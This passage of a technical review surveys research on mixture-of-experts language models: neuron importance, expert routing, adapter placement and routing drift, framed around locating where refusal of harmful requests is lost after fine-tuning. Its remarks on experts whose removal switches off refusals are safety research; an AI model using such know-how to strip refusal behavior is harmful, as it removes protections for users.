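Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the neurons inside experts. An expert has one neuron for each unit of its internal width, so those in Qwen3-30B-A3B have 768 each. On token $t$, neuron $n$ in expert $i$ has an activation $a_{i,n,t}$, and it adds the vector $g_{i,t}\,a_{i,n,t}\,w_{i,n}$ to the layer's output, where $w_{i,n}$ is the neuron's column in the expert's down matrix. The importance score for a body of text $D$ combines the sizes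 of these contributions:

$$I_{i,n}(D)=\lVert w_{i,n}\rVert\sqrt{\sum_{t\in D}\left(g_{i,t}\,a_{i,n,t}\right)^2}$$

A neuron gets a high score if its expert runs often with large gate weights and the neuron itself is strongly active. Tokens not routed to that expert add nothing to the score, because their $g_{i,t}$ is zero.

The team scored every routed neuron in six models on nine groups of text. Chat, math, medicine and Chinese each had one group of multiple-choice questions and one of free text, while code had only free text. Each group had 128 documents, split into two halves. In each layer, the team selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons for each group, which is 6,144 of 98,304 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then measured how much these sets overlapped between the two halves of a group and between different groups. Random sets would overlap by about 6.25%.

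| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Selected neurons in the top tenth of experts | Correlation with routing preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 73% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 74% | 0.57 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 42% | 0.37 |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 64% | 0.64 |

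Overlap was 58% to 74% within a domain and 15% to 24% across domains, and the gap remained when the team selected 1% or 12.5% of neurons instead. "Domain" here includes the format of the text as well as its subject. Averaged over all models and selection sizes, multiple-choice and free text on the same subject shared only 35% of their neurons. A comparison of harmful and harmless prompts could therefore pick up differences in format if the two sets are formatted differently.

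A domain's selected neurons are concentrated in relatively few experts (fourth column), so two samples from one domain could overlap just because they use the same experts. Zhou and colleagues tested this by choosing neurons at random while keeping the number selected in each expert fixed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this gave an expected overlap within a domain of 38%, compared with the 66% they observed. The domain therefore affects which neurons matter inside an expert, as well as which experts run.

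Experts contain a mix of neurons from different domains. To measure this, the team kept only the neurons selected for a single domain and calculated each domain's share of them in every expert. For example, if medical neurons make up 10% of these exclusive neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert, that expert is enriched for medicine by a factor of three. Enriched experts made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of their domain's exclusive neurons, though they could also hold other domains' neurons. On text that the team had not used to select neurons, an expert's enrichment correlated with its routing preference, as the last column shows.

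Some of that correlation arises because the importance score includes how often the router picks the expert. Dividing each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert received lowered the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.38. They stayed positive in all six models, but they are weak enough that routing poorly predicts neuron importance for many experts.

These results explain how both camps could reach their findings. Studies that compare domains find preferences because the router sends more of a domain's tokens to the experts that hold more than their share of that domain's neurons. Those experts also serve other domains, so studies that look for clean boundaries don't find any. Tokens common to all domains account for part of the overlap across domains, in line with the token-based view. Even on these tokens, though, neuron sets matched much better within a domain than across domains.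 The results are also consistent with the geometric argument, because neurons respond to the same hidden states that the router takes as input.

### What the rankings can miss

Zhou and colleagues also compared neuron rankings between successive checkpoints, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Between pretraining checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.84 for OpenMoE and 0.94 for OLMoE. Between post-training checkpoints, it was 0.997 to 0.998 for OLMoE and Instella, another open model. At first glance, post-training barely changes which neurons matter.

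But that median covers several stages, and the rankings changed most in the first, supervised fine-tuning. The correlation between rankings before and after this stage was 0.97 for OLMoE and only 0.85 for Instella. In Instella, it reordered neurons more than the two training stages before it. Later stages, such as training on preferences between answers, changed the rankings very little. Supervised fine-tuning is also the stage most like the fine-tunes that cause unwanted behavior, though a narrow fine-tune with a small adapter may well change the rankings less.

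Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that matter for safety even when the correlation is 0.998, because a few dozen neurons could be enough to change a specific behavior. An OLMoE layer has 65,536 routed neurons, and if 50 of them moved from the middle of the ranking to the very top, the correlation would still be about 0.999.

Neurons also score higher when they contribute often. Suppose one neuron makes a contribution of size 5 on each of 10 tokens and nothing elsewhere, while another makes one of size 0.5 on each of 10,000 tokens. Their scores are $5\sqrt{10}\approx 16$ and $0.5\sqrt{10{,}000}=50$. The neuron with the rare but strong effect ranks lower, and its score is zero if the sample leaves out those 10 tokens. None of the nine groups of text consists of harmful requests or refusals, so the rankings are weak evidence about neurons that matter mainly for refusing.

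Pruning results from the same work show how much the choice of text used to rank neurons matters. The team removed half the routed neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those with the highest total importance across eleven groups of text, including code. The model's score on MBPP, a Python programming benchmark, fell to 4.0. When they ranked neurons on only five groups of free text, the pruned model scored 66.8. If pruning by such a ranking can remove an ability as common as programming, it could easily remove a rare safety behavior.

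Finally, the score measures the size of a neuron's contribution but not its direction. Reversing the sign of $w_{i,n}$ would reverse the neuron's effect on the layer's output but leave its score unchanged. So the ranking can stay stable even if what the neurons do changes.

### Attention heads and the choice of experts

The router reads the state after attention, so an expert preference may originate in an attention head. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove that routing based on attention output can work perfectly in a simple case. Their data consist of sentence templates, such as "X is in Y", filled in from a table of facts. In the one-layer model they construct, one attention head encodes the template and another encodes the subject. The router uses the template to choose an expert, and that expert looks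 up the answer. The proof shows that a model with one expert per task can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce it. In their experiments on synthetic data, tasks corresponded to experts much more clearly when the training objective explicitly rewarded that correspondence.

The most direct evidence for a trained model is in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies factual recall in Qwen1.5-MoE with prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". It measures recall by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), where a prompt scores 1 if the right answer is the model's top choice, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Suppressing a single attention head in layer 19 cut the average gate probability of the top four experts by 54% and lowered MRR by 29%. Forcing the model to use one particular expert in layer 20, whatever its router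 score, "recovered 85% of the original MRR".

If that means the score reached 85% of its original value, up from 71% after the head was suppressed, then forcing the expert recovered about half the loss. The head would then have affected the answer partly through this expert and partly in other ways.

The experiment supports the claim that attention influences expert selection, which the architecture already makes likely. It is weaker evidence that this head carries a specific signal for choosing the right expert. The main text reports no control head, so suppressing some other head might have had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that routers also become less confident when a text's words are shuffled or reversed, so a drop in gate probability could be a general response to unusual hidden states. One of the paths that Li, Wang and colleagues cite runs from a head in layer 22 to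 an expert in layer 21, which is impossible within a single pass because layer 21 runs first.

The forced expert was among the five experts with the most important neurons for capitals, for birthplaces and for languages, so it is not a specialist in capitals, either. Blocking the top ten experts for capitals lowered MRR from 0.71 to 0.40, while blocking the top ten for birthplaces lowered it only from 0.85 to 0.81. Two lists of experts made in the same way can therefore differ greatly in how much the model depends on them.

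### Why sparse routing does not contain an update

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* that a narrow fine-tune often affects a model's other abilities, even though each expert trains only on the tokens it receives. They froze dense Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, added a router and four LoRA experts to the feed-forward block in each layer, and trained these additions on eight tasks in turn. Each token used one expert. By the end, the smaller model's scores on the tasks had fallen by an average of 11.2 points from their level right after training on each one. With one shared adapter and no routing, they fell by 19.0 points, so routing reduced forgetting but did not prevent it.

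Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the router's input. Attention combines the outputs of all its heads into one vector before the router receives it. Linear classifiers could recover from this vector which dataset a text came from, the stance it took, how common the current token was, and the token's position in the text. The router has to make one choice for the whole combination of features, so it cannot send each feature to a different expert, and many combinations end up on the same route.

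To measure this mixing, the team defined an effective composition number for each route $r$ (here, the choice of one expert in one layer):

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}(r)=\frac{1}{\sum_c p(c\mid r)^2}$$

Here $p(c\mid r)$ is the share of the route's old-task tokens that have feature combination $c$. Suppose tokens come from two domains and are either common or rare, which makes four combinations. If a route receives all four equally, then $N_{\mathrm{eff}}=1/(4\times0.25^2)=4$. If one combination makes up 70% of its tokens and the others 10% each, then $N_{\mathrm{eff}}=1/(0.49+0.03)\approx1.9$. If it receives only one combination, then $N_{\mathrm{eff}}=1$.

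$N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ limits the share of tokens that a few combinations can account for. If an update spares $m$ combinations, the share of old-task tokens outside them is at least $1-\sqrt{m/N_{\mathrm{eff}}}$, so more mixing leaves more of the old material exposed. With $m=1$, this lower bound is 50% for the evenly mixed route in the example, where the true share is 75%. For the uneven route, the bound is 28%, and the true share is 30% if the update spares the most common combination.

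Chen and colleagues found that tokens with the same combination pushed the trained weights in similar directions, while tokens with different combinations pushed them in nearly unrelated directions, with cosine similarities close to zero. Unrelated directions do not by themselves cause the exposed material to be forgotten, because a small step at right angles to another combination's gradient barely changes that combination's loss. Their theorem therefore has to assume that an update is likely enough to harm the combinations it does not spare. Under that assumption, the lower bound on expected forgetting rises with $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$.

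Consistent with this account, routes with a higher $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ had larger increases in old-task loss after further training. This association may not be causal, because the more mixed routes might also have received more of the new training.

A comparison of two designs comes closer to a causal test. The team split the router's input into eight slices, each with its own router and four experts, and compared this with a single router that chose 5 of 26 experts. The two designs had matched parameter counts, and each allowed about 65,000 routes. In the smaller model, average forgetting was 4.5 points with separate routers and 9.3 with the single router. In the 8-billion-parameter model, separate routers made little difference: forgetting was 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 for the original four-expert version.

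All of these experiments used small dense models that the team converted to MoE, and the route analysis used only the smaller model and two datasets. Models pretrained with 128 experts per layer may separate features better, but probably not completely, since Lasy and colleagues found many unrelated subjects within single experts in OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B. If the tokens in a fine-tuning set share an expert with tokens that matter for refusal, training could change how that expert handles both while leaving the routing almost the same.

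### From a routing preference to a test

Suppose the router sends 20% of the tokens in harmful requests to one expert, and 6% of the tokens in other text. That expert may contribute to refusals, but it may also respond to words about chemistry or to the phrasing of the test questions. Comparing harmful and harmless requests on the same topics and in the same format would rule out some of these explanations. The comparison should include generated tokens, since the prompt alone may not show which experts the model uses when it answers.

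If the preference survives, it is a reason to test the expert. Lasy and colleagues point out that published examples of language experts, code experts and experts whose removal switches off refusals show only that each expert takes part in something, not that it does nothing else. Showing that the expert carries a change in behavior still requires component swaps with matched controls. Because the expert probably has other uses, the test should also measure unrelated abilities.

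A shortlist based on routing will also miss some experts. In the models Zhou and colleagues studied, 17% to 34% of the neurons exclusive to a domain were in experts that were not enriched for it. If much of the behavior remains after swapping the whole shortlist, it may come from the other experts or from attention.

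## What changes when attention, experts or the router are trained

Another way to compare attention, experts and the router is to train each one separately and freeze the rest. The results show how well each part can learn a task, what the model loses, and how much its routing changes. These results are weaker evidence about a model whose developers trained several parts together.

### Task accuracy by placement

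Li and colleagues compared placements in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained each model on up to 80,000 worked math solutions and, separately, on converting instructions for home appliances into structured commands, a task the base models did poorly. For each placement they tried several learning rates, with three random seeds each, and kept the rate with the best task score. They tested the same checkpoints on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multi-subject exam, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Except in the two double-budget rows below, the placements had similar numbers of trainable weights (50 to 54 million on Qwen3).

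| Trained parts | Task accuracy | Change in MMLU-Pro | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 68.6% | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| Experts and router | 68.1% | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Attention and experts | 67.0% | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Attention, experts and router, double budget | 64.9% | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Attention and experts, double budget | 64.8% | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| Attention | 61.7% | −10.4 | −7.9 |

Expert-only training gave the best task accuracy, 6.9 points above attention-only training. Attention-only training also damaged general ability the most, even though the models learned the least from it. Splitting the budget between attention and experts reduced general ability less than training experts alone, so training attention does not always cause such damage. The learning rate may partly explain the difference. Li and colleagues chose it by task score, and attention adapters may have needed a higher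 rate to learn the tasks, which would have harmed the models' other abilities.

Doubling the budget for attention and experts lowered task accuracy from 67.0% to 64.8%, so a lack of capacity was probably not what held these models back. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The team's next experiment included a setup with the same listed settings as "experts and router", but it scored 68.4% instead of 68.1% and lost 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 2.0. Differences of a point or two in general ability could therefore be noise.

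A separate test on Qwen3 also favored the experts. It used MoE²-LoRA, in which a learned router picks adapters from a shared pool. Moving part of the budget from the pool to attention lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 81.6% on appliance commands and from 60.0% to 56.6% on math.

The expert adapter in the main comparison was the single branch that runs on every token, so it resembles an added shared expert more than a change to particular routed experts. Its high score suggests that these tasks can be learned well in the feed-forward part of a layer, but it is not evidence that they can be learned well in a few routed experts.

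### Adapters beside the experts and inside them

Li and colleagues next varied the form of the expert adapter. They froze attention and trained a small router adapter in every run.

| Expert adapter | Task accuracy | Change in MMLU-Pro | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-2 update to each expert's own matrices | 69.1% | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Rank-1 update to each expert's own matrices | 68.5% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
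| One rank-256 branch beside the whole block | 68.4% | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| One rank-2 branch beside each routed expert | 64.7% | −5.0 | −4.6 |

A rank-1 update to the experts' own matrices matched a rank-256 branch on the tasks. The reason is that the two kinds of adapter change the output differently. A branch adds $Cx$ to the output, where $x$ is the input and $C$ is a matrix of rank $r$, so all its corrections lie in the same $r$ directions. An expert computes

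$$E(x)=D\,[\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux]$$

where $G$, $U$ and $D$ are its gate, up and down matrices, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Adding a rank-1 update $ab^\top$ to $U$ changes the output by

$$(b\cdot x)\,D\,\mathrm{diag}(a)\,\sigma(Gx)$$

The factor $\sigma(Gx)$ changes with the input, so the correction can point in many different directions even though the update has rank 1.

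To measure this, Li and colleagues computed an effective rank, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where each $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the layer's output change along one direction. It equals $n$ when the change is spread evenly over $n$ directions. In Qwen3, it averaged 64 and 69 on the two tasks for the rank-1 updates, but only 25 and 21 for the rank-256 branch. The inputs were artificial, so the values on real text may differ. Still, a low-rank expert adapter does not necessarily have simple effects.

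Adapters beside individual experts did worst. This is compatible with the results of *Parameter-Efficient Routed Fine-Tuning* (2025), which used a different baseline. That paper argues that an MoE model needs a mixture of adapters to match its mixture of experts. It reports that routed adapters improved performance by up to 17.2% (relative) over methods that ignore the MoE structure, with the same number of active adapter weights. Routed adapters could beat a method designed for dense models and still do worse than updates to the experts' own weights.

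### Training only the most-used experts

If a task uses a small set of experts, training only those might be enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, introduced this idea as expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT). They tested it on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 routed experts and two shared experts in each MoE layer. The method has four steps:

1. Run a sample of the training data through the model. They used 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens.
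2. Score each routed expert in each layer, either by its share of the layer's expert selections or by its average gate weight.
3. Starting with the highest-scoring expert, select experts until their scores $R_i$ add up to a threshold: $\sum_{i\in S}R_i\ge p$.
4. Train the full weights of the selected experts and freeze everything else, including the router.

With the first scoring rule, $p$ was 0.2, so the experts chosen for training had to account for at least 20% of the router's selections. If the load were even, that would take 13 of the 64 experts. The method trained only 5% to 15% of experts in most layers, because each task's tokens were concentrated on a few of them. Tokens could still go to the frozen experts.

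Across math, code and four specialized tasks, ESFT raised the average score from 33.6 to 49.4 with the selection score and to 50.2 with the gate score. Full fine-tuning reached 51.0, and LoRA on nearly all the weights reached 44.9. General ability, averaged over seven other benchmarks, fell from 62.4 to 61.5 after ESFT with the selection score, 60.6 after ESFT with the gate score, and 58.8 after full fine-tuning.

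The choice of experts mattered less than these results suggest. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen experts instead, average task performance was only 2.8 points lower than with experts chosen by selection score, and 4.4 points lower than with those chosen by gate score. Random experts therefore kept 82% and 73% of the gains. Much of the difference came from translating Cherokee into English, where random experts did 13.5 and 20.4 points worse. Even when a model routes a task heavily to certain experts, it can learn the task without those particular experts being trained.

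Later comparisons have been mixed. He et al. used ESFT as a baseline on six MoE models, and its average score was lower than ordinary fine-tuning's in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than two points. Li et al. tested a similar method that adapts only the experts the router uses most for the task. It averaged 64.8% with rank-32 updates to eight experts per layer in Qwen3 and Gemma, and rank-16 updates to four per layer in GPT-OSS. Rank-1 updates to every expert reached 68.5% with about half as many expert-adapter weights.

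Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, found a small advantage for selective training in three other models. A method that trains only language-specific experts beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 points across three tasks in six languages.

Training only one layer worked much worse. Li and colleagues got just 39.4% accuracy when they trained all the expert and router weights in the last layer, even though on Qwen3 that is more than ten times as many trainable weights as the rank-1 updates had.

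### Training shared experts

Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite's shared experts, with and without the other parts (attention, the router and the embeddings). "Selected experts" are the routed experts that ESFT chose with the selection score.

| Trained parts | Trainable weights | Task score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 | 62.4 |
| Shared experts | 0.45 billion | 47.4 | 61.2 |
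| Selected experts | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Selected and shared experts | 1.85 billion | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Shared experts and other parts | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Selected experts, shared experts and other parts | 2.7 billion | 50.8 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |

The paper concludes that developers should give priority to the selected routed experts, because training shared parameters tends to reduce general ability. Its table supports this only by a small margin. Training the shared experts alone produced a gain of 13.6 points, compared with 15.6 for the selected experts, and used a third as many trainable weights. General ability was only 0.3 points lower than with the selected experts.

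The gains from training the shared experts and the selected experts also overlap almost completely. Training both gained 16.0 points, but it might have gained as much as 29.2 if the two sets had learned different things. Either set can apparently learn most of what these tasks require, so where a skill ends up after fine-tuning may depend mainly on which weights the developers made trainable.

This evidence comes from one model released in 2024, and the differences in general ability are small. Li and colleagues studied a newer model, Gemma, but kept its shared expert frozen, so their comparison does not test the same question. Related evidence, described below, comes from He and colleagues, who made some routed experts run on every token.

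### How attention and expert adapters shift routing

In *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) measured how the placement of LoRA adapters affects expert utilization when the router is frozen. They trained rank-8 adapters on attention, on the experts, or on both, for one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They fine-tuned Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, on coding instructions and OLMoE on clinical guidelines.

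Training only the attention adapters shifted utilization the most, and training only the expert adapters shifted it the least, as measured by correlation with the base model's utilization. Whenever attention was trained, the largest shifts were in the first four and last eight of Mixtral's 32 layers, and in the first three and last five of OLMoE's 16. The shifts from expert adapters were more even across layers, though slightly larger in the later ones.

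Mixtral's expert adapters shifted routing less than its attention adapters, even though they have about 17 times as many weights at rank 8. The number of trainable weights therefore doesn't explain the difference. All placements used the same learning rate, however, so the difference may be partly because the expert adapters learned less.

Wang, Li and Li attribute the result to the order of operations. Within each layer, an attention adapter acts before the router and an expert adapter acts after it. This order fully explains the result in the first MoE layer, where only the attention adapter can change which experts the router selects.

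This explanation is less complete for deeper layers, because changes to expert outputs also reach every later router. Another possible reason is that an attention adapter applies the same trained matrices to every token, which could push many hidden states in a consistent direction. Expert adapters apply different matrices to different tokens, so their effects on utilization may partly cancel out.

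The build-up of changes from layer to layer also doesn't explain why the middle layers moved so little. Accumulation alone should have made drift grow steadily with depth. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared English with other languages in untuned models, with routing differing most in the early and late layers. Those layers may be more sensitive to the kind of text, whatever causes the hidden states to change.

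Attention adapters shifted routing most in this study and damaged general ability most in Li and colleagues' comparison. The routing shift might have caused the damage, but neither team tested that. Training attention and experts together also shifted routing substantially in Mixtral and OLMoE, yet in Li and colleagues' models it damaged general ability less than training experts alone, which is evidence against that explanation.

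### Rerouting tokens or changing the experts

A fine-tuned MoE model can handle a task differently by sending tokens to different experts or by changing what the same experts compute. He et al. compared methods that seem to differ in this respect. Their own method, ExpertCondenser, changed router probabilities less than ordinary fine-tuning did but changed layer outputs more. DenseMixer, which trains the router as if every expert had run, changed the probabilities substantially, as ordinary fine-tuning did.

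ExpertCondenser makes a small set of routed experts $J$, usually two, run on every token. The other places go to the highest-scoring remaining experts:

$$S_t=J\cup\mathrm{TopK}_{i\notin J}\,(s_{i,t}+b_i,\;k-|J|)$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the raw router score, and $b_i$ is a trained bias that gradually pushes less useful experts out of the selection. Unlike ordinary shared experts, the experts in $J$ keep a gate weight that varies from token to token. They also receive a training signal from every token, unlike the other routed experts.

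On four difficult math and science benchmarks, Qwen3 averaged 70.2 with this method and 66.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. The token-dependent gate seems to be essential, because the improvement disappeared when He and colleagues gave the extra path the same fixed weight for every token.

They also changed the trained models so that the experts in $J$ had to compete for selection like any others. Math accuracy fell in both models tested, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They take this as evidence that the always-active experts had gathered knowledge from rarely used ones. But a model trained with two experts always active would probably do worse when they no longer are, so the test shows that the model depends on those experts but doesn't show where their knowledge came from.

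He and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning adapts a model partly by rerouting tokens. The larger routing drift under ordinary fine-tuning is consistent with this, but the drift could also be a by-product, as it mostly was in Aleksandrov and colleagues' replay experiments. Low drift in router probabilities can also be misleading, because ExpertCondenser forces two experts into every selection and so changes which experts run even if the probabilities stay the same.

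### Keeping the router near its starting point

Lee and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning works better when the router stays close to the base model's. Their method, Router Prior Bias, first records the base router's average probability for each expert over the prompt and over the answer of each training example. During training it adds a bias to the current router's scores $z_{i,t}$:

$$z'_{i,t}=z_{i,t}+\beta\left(\log c_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log c_j\right)$$

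where $c_i$ is the recorded probability, limited to a fixed range, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bias. Experts that the base model favored for that text get a higher score, but the router remains trainable and can still choose differently for each token. Lee and colleagues remove the bias before testing the model.

Moonlight-16B-A3B, which has 64 routed experts per layer, was trained on 20,000 math examples. With the bias, it averaged 45.77 on math benchmarks, compared with 29.44 for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.91 for fine-tuning with a load-balancing penalty. On other subjects, it scored 19.53 with the bias, 15.65 with ordinary fine-tuning and 14.97 with the penalty.

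The form of the bias mattered little. Penalizing changes to the router's weights, probabilities or scores worked about as well. All four methods averaged between 27.2 and 28.3 across nine benchmarks, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged 20.3 and load balancing averaged 20.6.

However, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning depended on the model and the data. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bias scored 57.58 after math training and ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.96, but this difference was within the variation between seeds. After training on code, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher, 64.10 to 63.13. On Moonlight, with a different math dataset of about 94,000 examples, the bias scored only 0.96 points higher.

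Next, the team tested how strictly training should preserve the base routing. In the strict versions, the model selected experts using only the recorded probabilities, so every token in a prompt used the same set, as did every token in an answer. The team also shuffled the recorded probabilities among experts, either within groups that the base model tends to select together or across those groups. The last column shows how closely the tuned model's groups match the base model's, where 1 means identical.

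| Constraint during math training | Average score | Match with base groups |
|---|---|---|
| Soft bias, original probabilities | 28.27 | 0.631 |
| Soft bias, shuffled within groups | 27.23 | 0.632 |
| Forced selection, shuffled within groups | 18.77 | 0.634 |
| Forced selection, shuffled across groups | 3.59 | 0.642 |

When Lee and colleagues used a soft bias, shuffling the probabilities within groups lowered the score by only about one point. Forcing the selection with probabilities shuffled the same way lowered it by another 8.5 points. Forced selection did much worse than the soft bias even with unshuffled probabilities.

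Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of token-by-token choice of experts. A digit, a comma and a technical term in the same prompt may need different experts, but the forced version gives them all the same ones. A mismatch between training and testing may also have contributed, because they forced the selection only during training, so the model was trained with one set of routes and tested with another.

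The group match rose slightly as performance collapsed. A developer who picked the model with routing most similar to the base model's would have chosen the worst one. Routing similarity can be a useful sign among softly constrained models, but it does not by itself preserve ability.

Load balancing scored lowest in both Qwen3 comparisons and on Moonlight with the larger dataset, although the gap in one Qwen3 comparison was within the noise. Li and colleagues also found that task accuracy fell from 68.5% to 58.6% as they raised the weight of the load-balancing penalty from 0 to 0.1. A penalty that spreads tokens evenly can work against the uneven routing that a narrow task needs.

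### Routing after training on new languages

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* describes training that was meant to change the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. The training data was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. Nvidia's Nemotron has 128 routed experts and one shared expert in each MoE layer. Most of its other layers are Mamba-2 layers, which process sequences without attention.

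They measured each expert's language preference from its average router probability on Hebrew, $a^{\mathrm{he}}$, and on English, $a^{\mathrm{en}}$:

$$\mathrm{LSI}=\frac{a^{\mathrm{he}}-a^{\mathrm{en}}}{a^{\mathrm{he}}+a^{\mathrm{en}}}$$

An expert counted as Hebrew-specific if this index was above 0.1, meaning its probability was at least 22% higher on Hebrew than on English. It counted as English-specific if the index was below −0.1 and as neutral in between.

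| Model | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, base | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 123 |
| Nemotron, continued pretraining | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| Qwen3, base | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, continued pretraining | 22 | 19 | 87 |

Language-specific experts nearly vanished in Nemotron but only declined in Qwen3. The two models differ in architecture, pretraining data and routing, and only Nemotron has a shared expert, so the comparison does not show which difference matters.

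Averaging may also explain part of the near-disappearance. The index for "expert 5" is an average over the experts numbered 5 in every layer, although these experts are unrelated. If half of them were strongly specialized for Hebrew and half for English, the average would be close to zero and expert 5 would count as neutral. Specialization within layers probably weakened as well, but a separate count for each layer would be better evidence.

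These models were trained with a small load-balancing penalty, weighted at 0.002. In a preliminary test, a weight of zero kept routing closer to the base model and hindered adaptation to Hebrew, while a weight of 0.02 made training unstable. In the results of Lee and of Li and their colleagues, by contrast, no penalty was usually better. The purpose of the training may explain the difference. A narrow fine-tune can reuse the model's existing routes, but a model trained on little Hebrew may need new ones.

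Deng and colleagues fine-tuned three MoE models on math, logic and general-knowledge questions in six languages other than English. In Qwen1.5-MoE, ordinary fine-tuning on math brought the routing of Arabic, Bengali and Chinese only modestly closer to that of English. But in the two model-language pairs they tracked during training, the model increasingly selected "task experts", which are experts it had used more for English problems it answered correctly than for general English text.

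They then added a loss term to their own method, RA-MoE. The term pulls the model's routing in the target language toward its English routing on problems it had solved only in English. RA-MoE beat ordinary fine-tuning in 53 of 54 comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.4 points. The term also trains the weights that produce the hidden states, so better routing may not account for the whole gain. Still, Lee and colleagues improved some models by keeping routing close to the base model's, while Deng and colleagues improved theirs by moving it toward a route that had worked, so the amount of drift alone does not show whether a change in routing is harmful.

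### Why studies disagree about routing drift

Reports range from subtle shifts in routing to a nearly complete loss of language preferences. They come from very different experiments:

| Study | Training | Text measured | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and Li | Small adapters, frozen router, one epoch | Fine-tuning data | Expert utilization | Subtle, largest with attention adapters |
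| Lee and colleagues | Whole model, 20,000 examples | Held-out text from the same source | Top-*k* overlap | About half of selected experts replaced |
| Deng and colleagues | Fine-tuning on translated tasks | Task questions and answers | Difference between languages | Modest |
| *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* | Continued pretraining in two languages | Mainly translated talks | Language preference | Large in Nemotron, moderate in Qwen3 |

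The learning rate should affect routing drift because two experts swap only if the update outweighs the gap between their scores, and a higher rate usually makes larger updates. Wang, Chen and colleagues settled on 10⁻⁵ for ESFT and 10⁻⁴ for LoRA, while Li and colleagues tried rates up to 10⁻³. None of these comparisons varied the learning rate alone while measuring routing, so the effect on drift is an inference from the routing formula.

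Routing can also change more when training runs longer. In Deng and colleagues' runs, routers selected task experts more often as training went on, so measuring early would have shown less change than measuring at the end. In Nemotron, continued pretraining left fewer language-specific experts than supervised fine-tuning did, although the two kinds of training differ in more than the amount of data.

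An adapter may shift the hidden states of some texts much more than others, so measured routing drift can depend on the text used. Most of these studies measured routing on text similar to the training data, so their results are a poor guide to drift on harmful requests, which needs to be measured separately. The sample must also be large enough to give a stable utilization profile.

One measure can miss a difference that another shows. After Lee and colleagues trained Moonlight on code, top-*k* overlap with the base model was 0.482 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.481 with their bias, so both versions had replaced about half of the selected experts. Expert utilization was also in the same range for all the methods. Yet the two versions had average scores of 33.3 and 39.6, respectively. Similarly, the stable neuron rankings that Zhou and colleagues found in post-training do not rule out large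 changes in routing.

### Task accuracy and unwanted behavior

Two adapters can learn a task about equally well and have very different side effects, so good task accuracy from a placement does not show where an unwanted behavior is carried. Li and colleagues compared two versions of MoE²-LoRA on Qwen3. The original places its adapters beside the expert block, and their redesign places them in the experts' own weights. The original scored 84.0% on appliance commands and the redesign 81.8%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the original scored 18.1, a little over half the base model's score of about 34.4, while the redesign scored 36.0.

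The overlap between shared and selected experts in ESFT is another reason not to infer where a behavior is located from separate training runs. If a developer trains attention and experts together and the model stops refusing harmful requests, the expert adapter might cause most of the task improvement and the attention adapter most of the loss of refusal, or the reverse.

Retraining with only expert adapters would produce a new model, which might or might not have the same problem. This can be a sensible way to avoid the behavior in the next version if the developer tests for it. To find the cause in the existing model, the developer has to run component swaps on it and measure both refusals and task accuracy.

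## Where refusal is lost after fine-tuning

One explanation for the loss of refusal in MoE models blames the choice of experts. It has four steps:

1. The router sends harmful requests to certain experts.
2. Those experts help the model refuse.
3. Fine-tuning changes the routing, so harmful requests go to other experts.
4. The model refuses less often.

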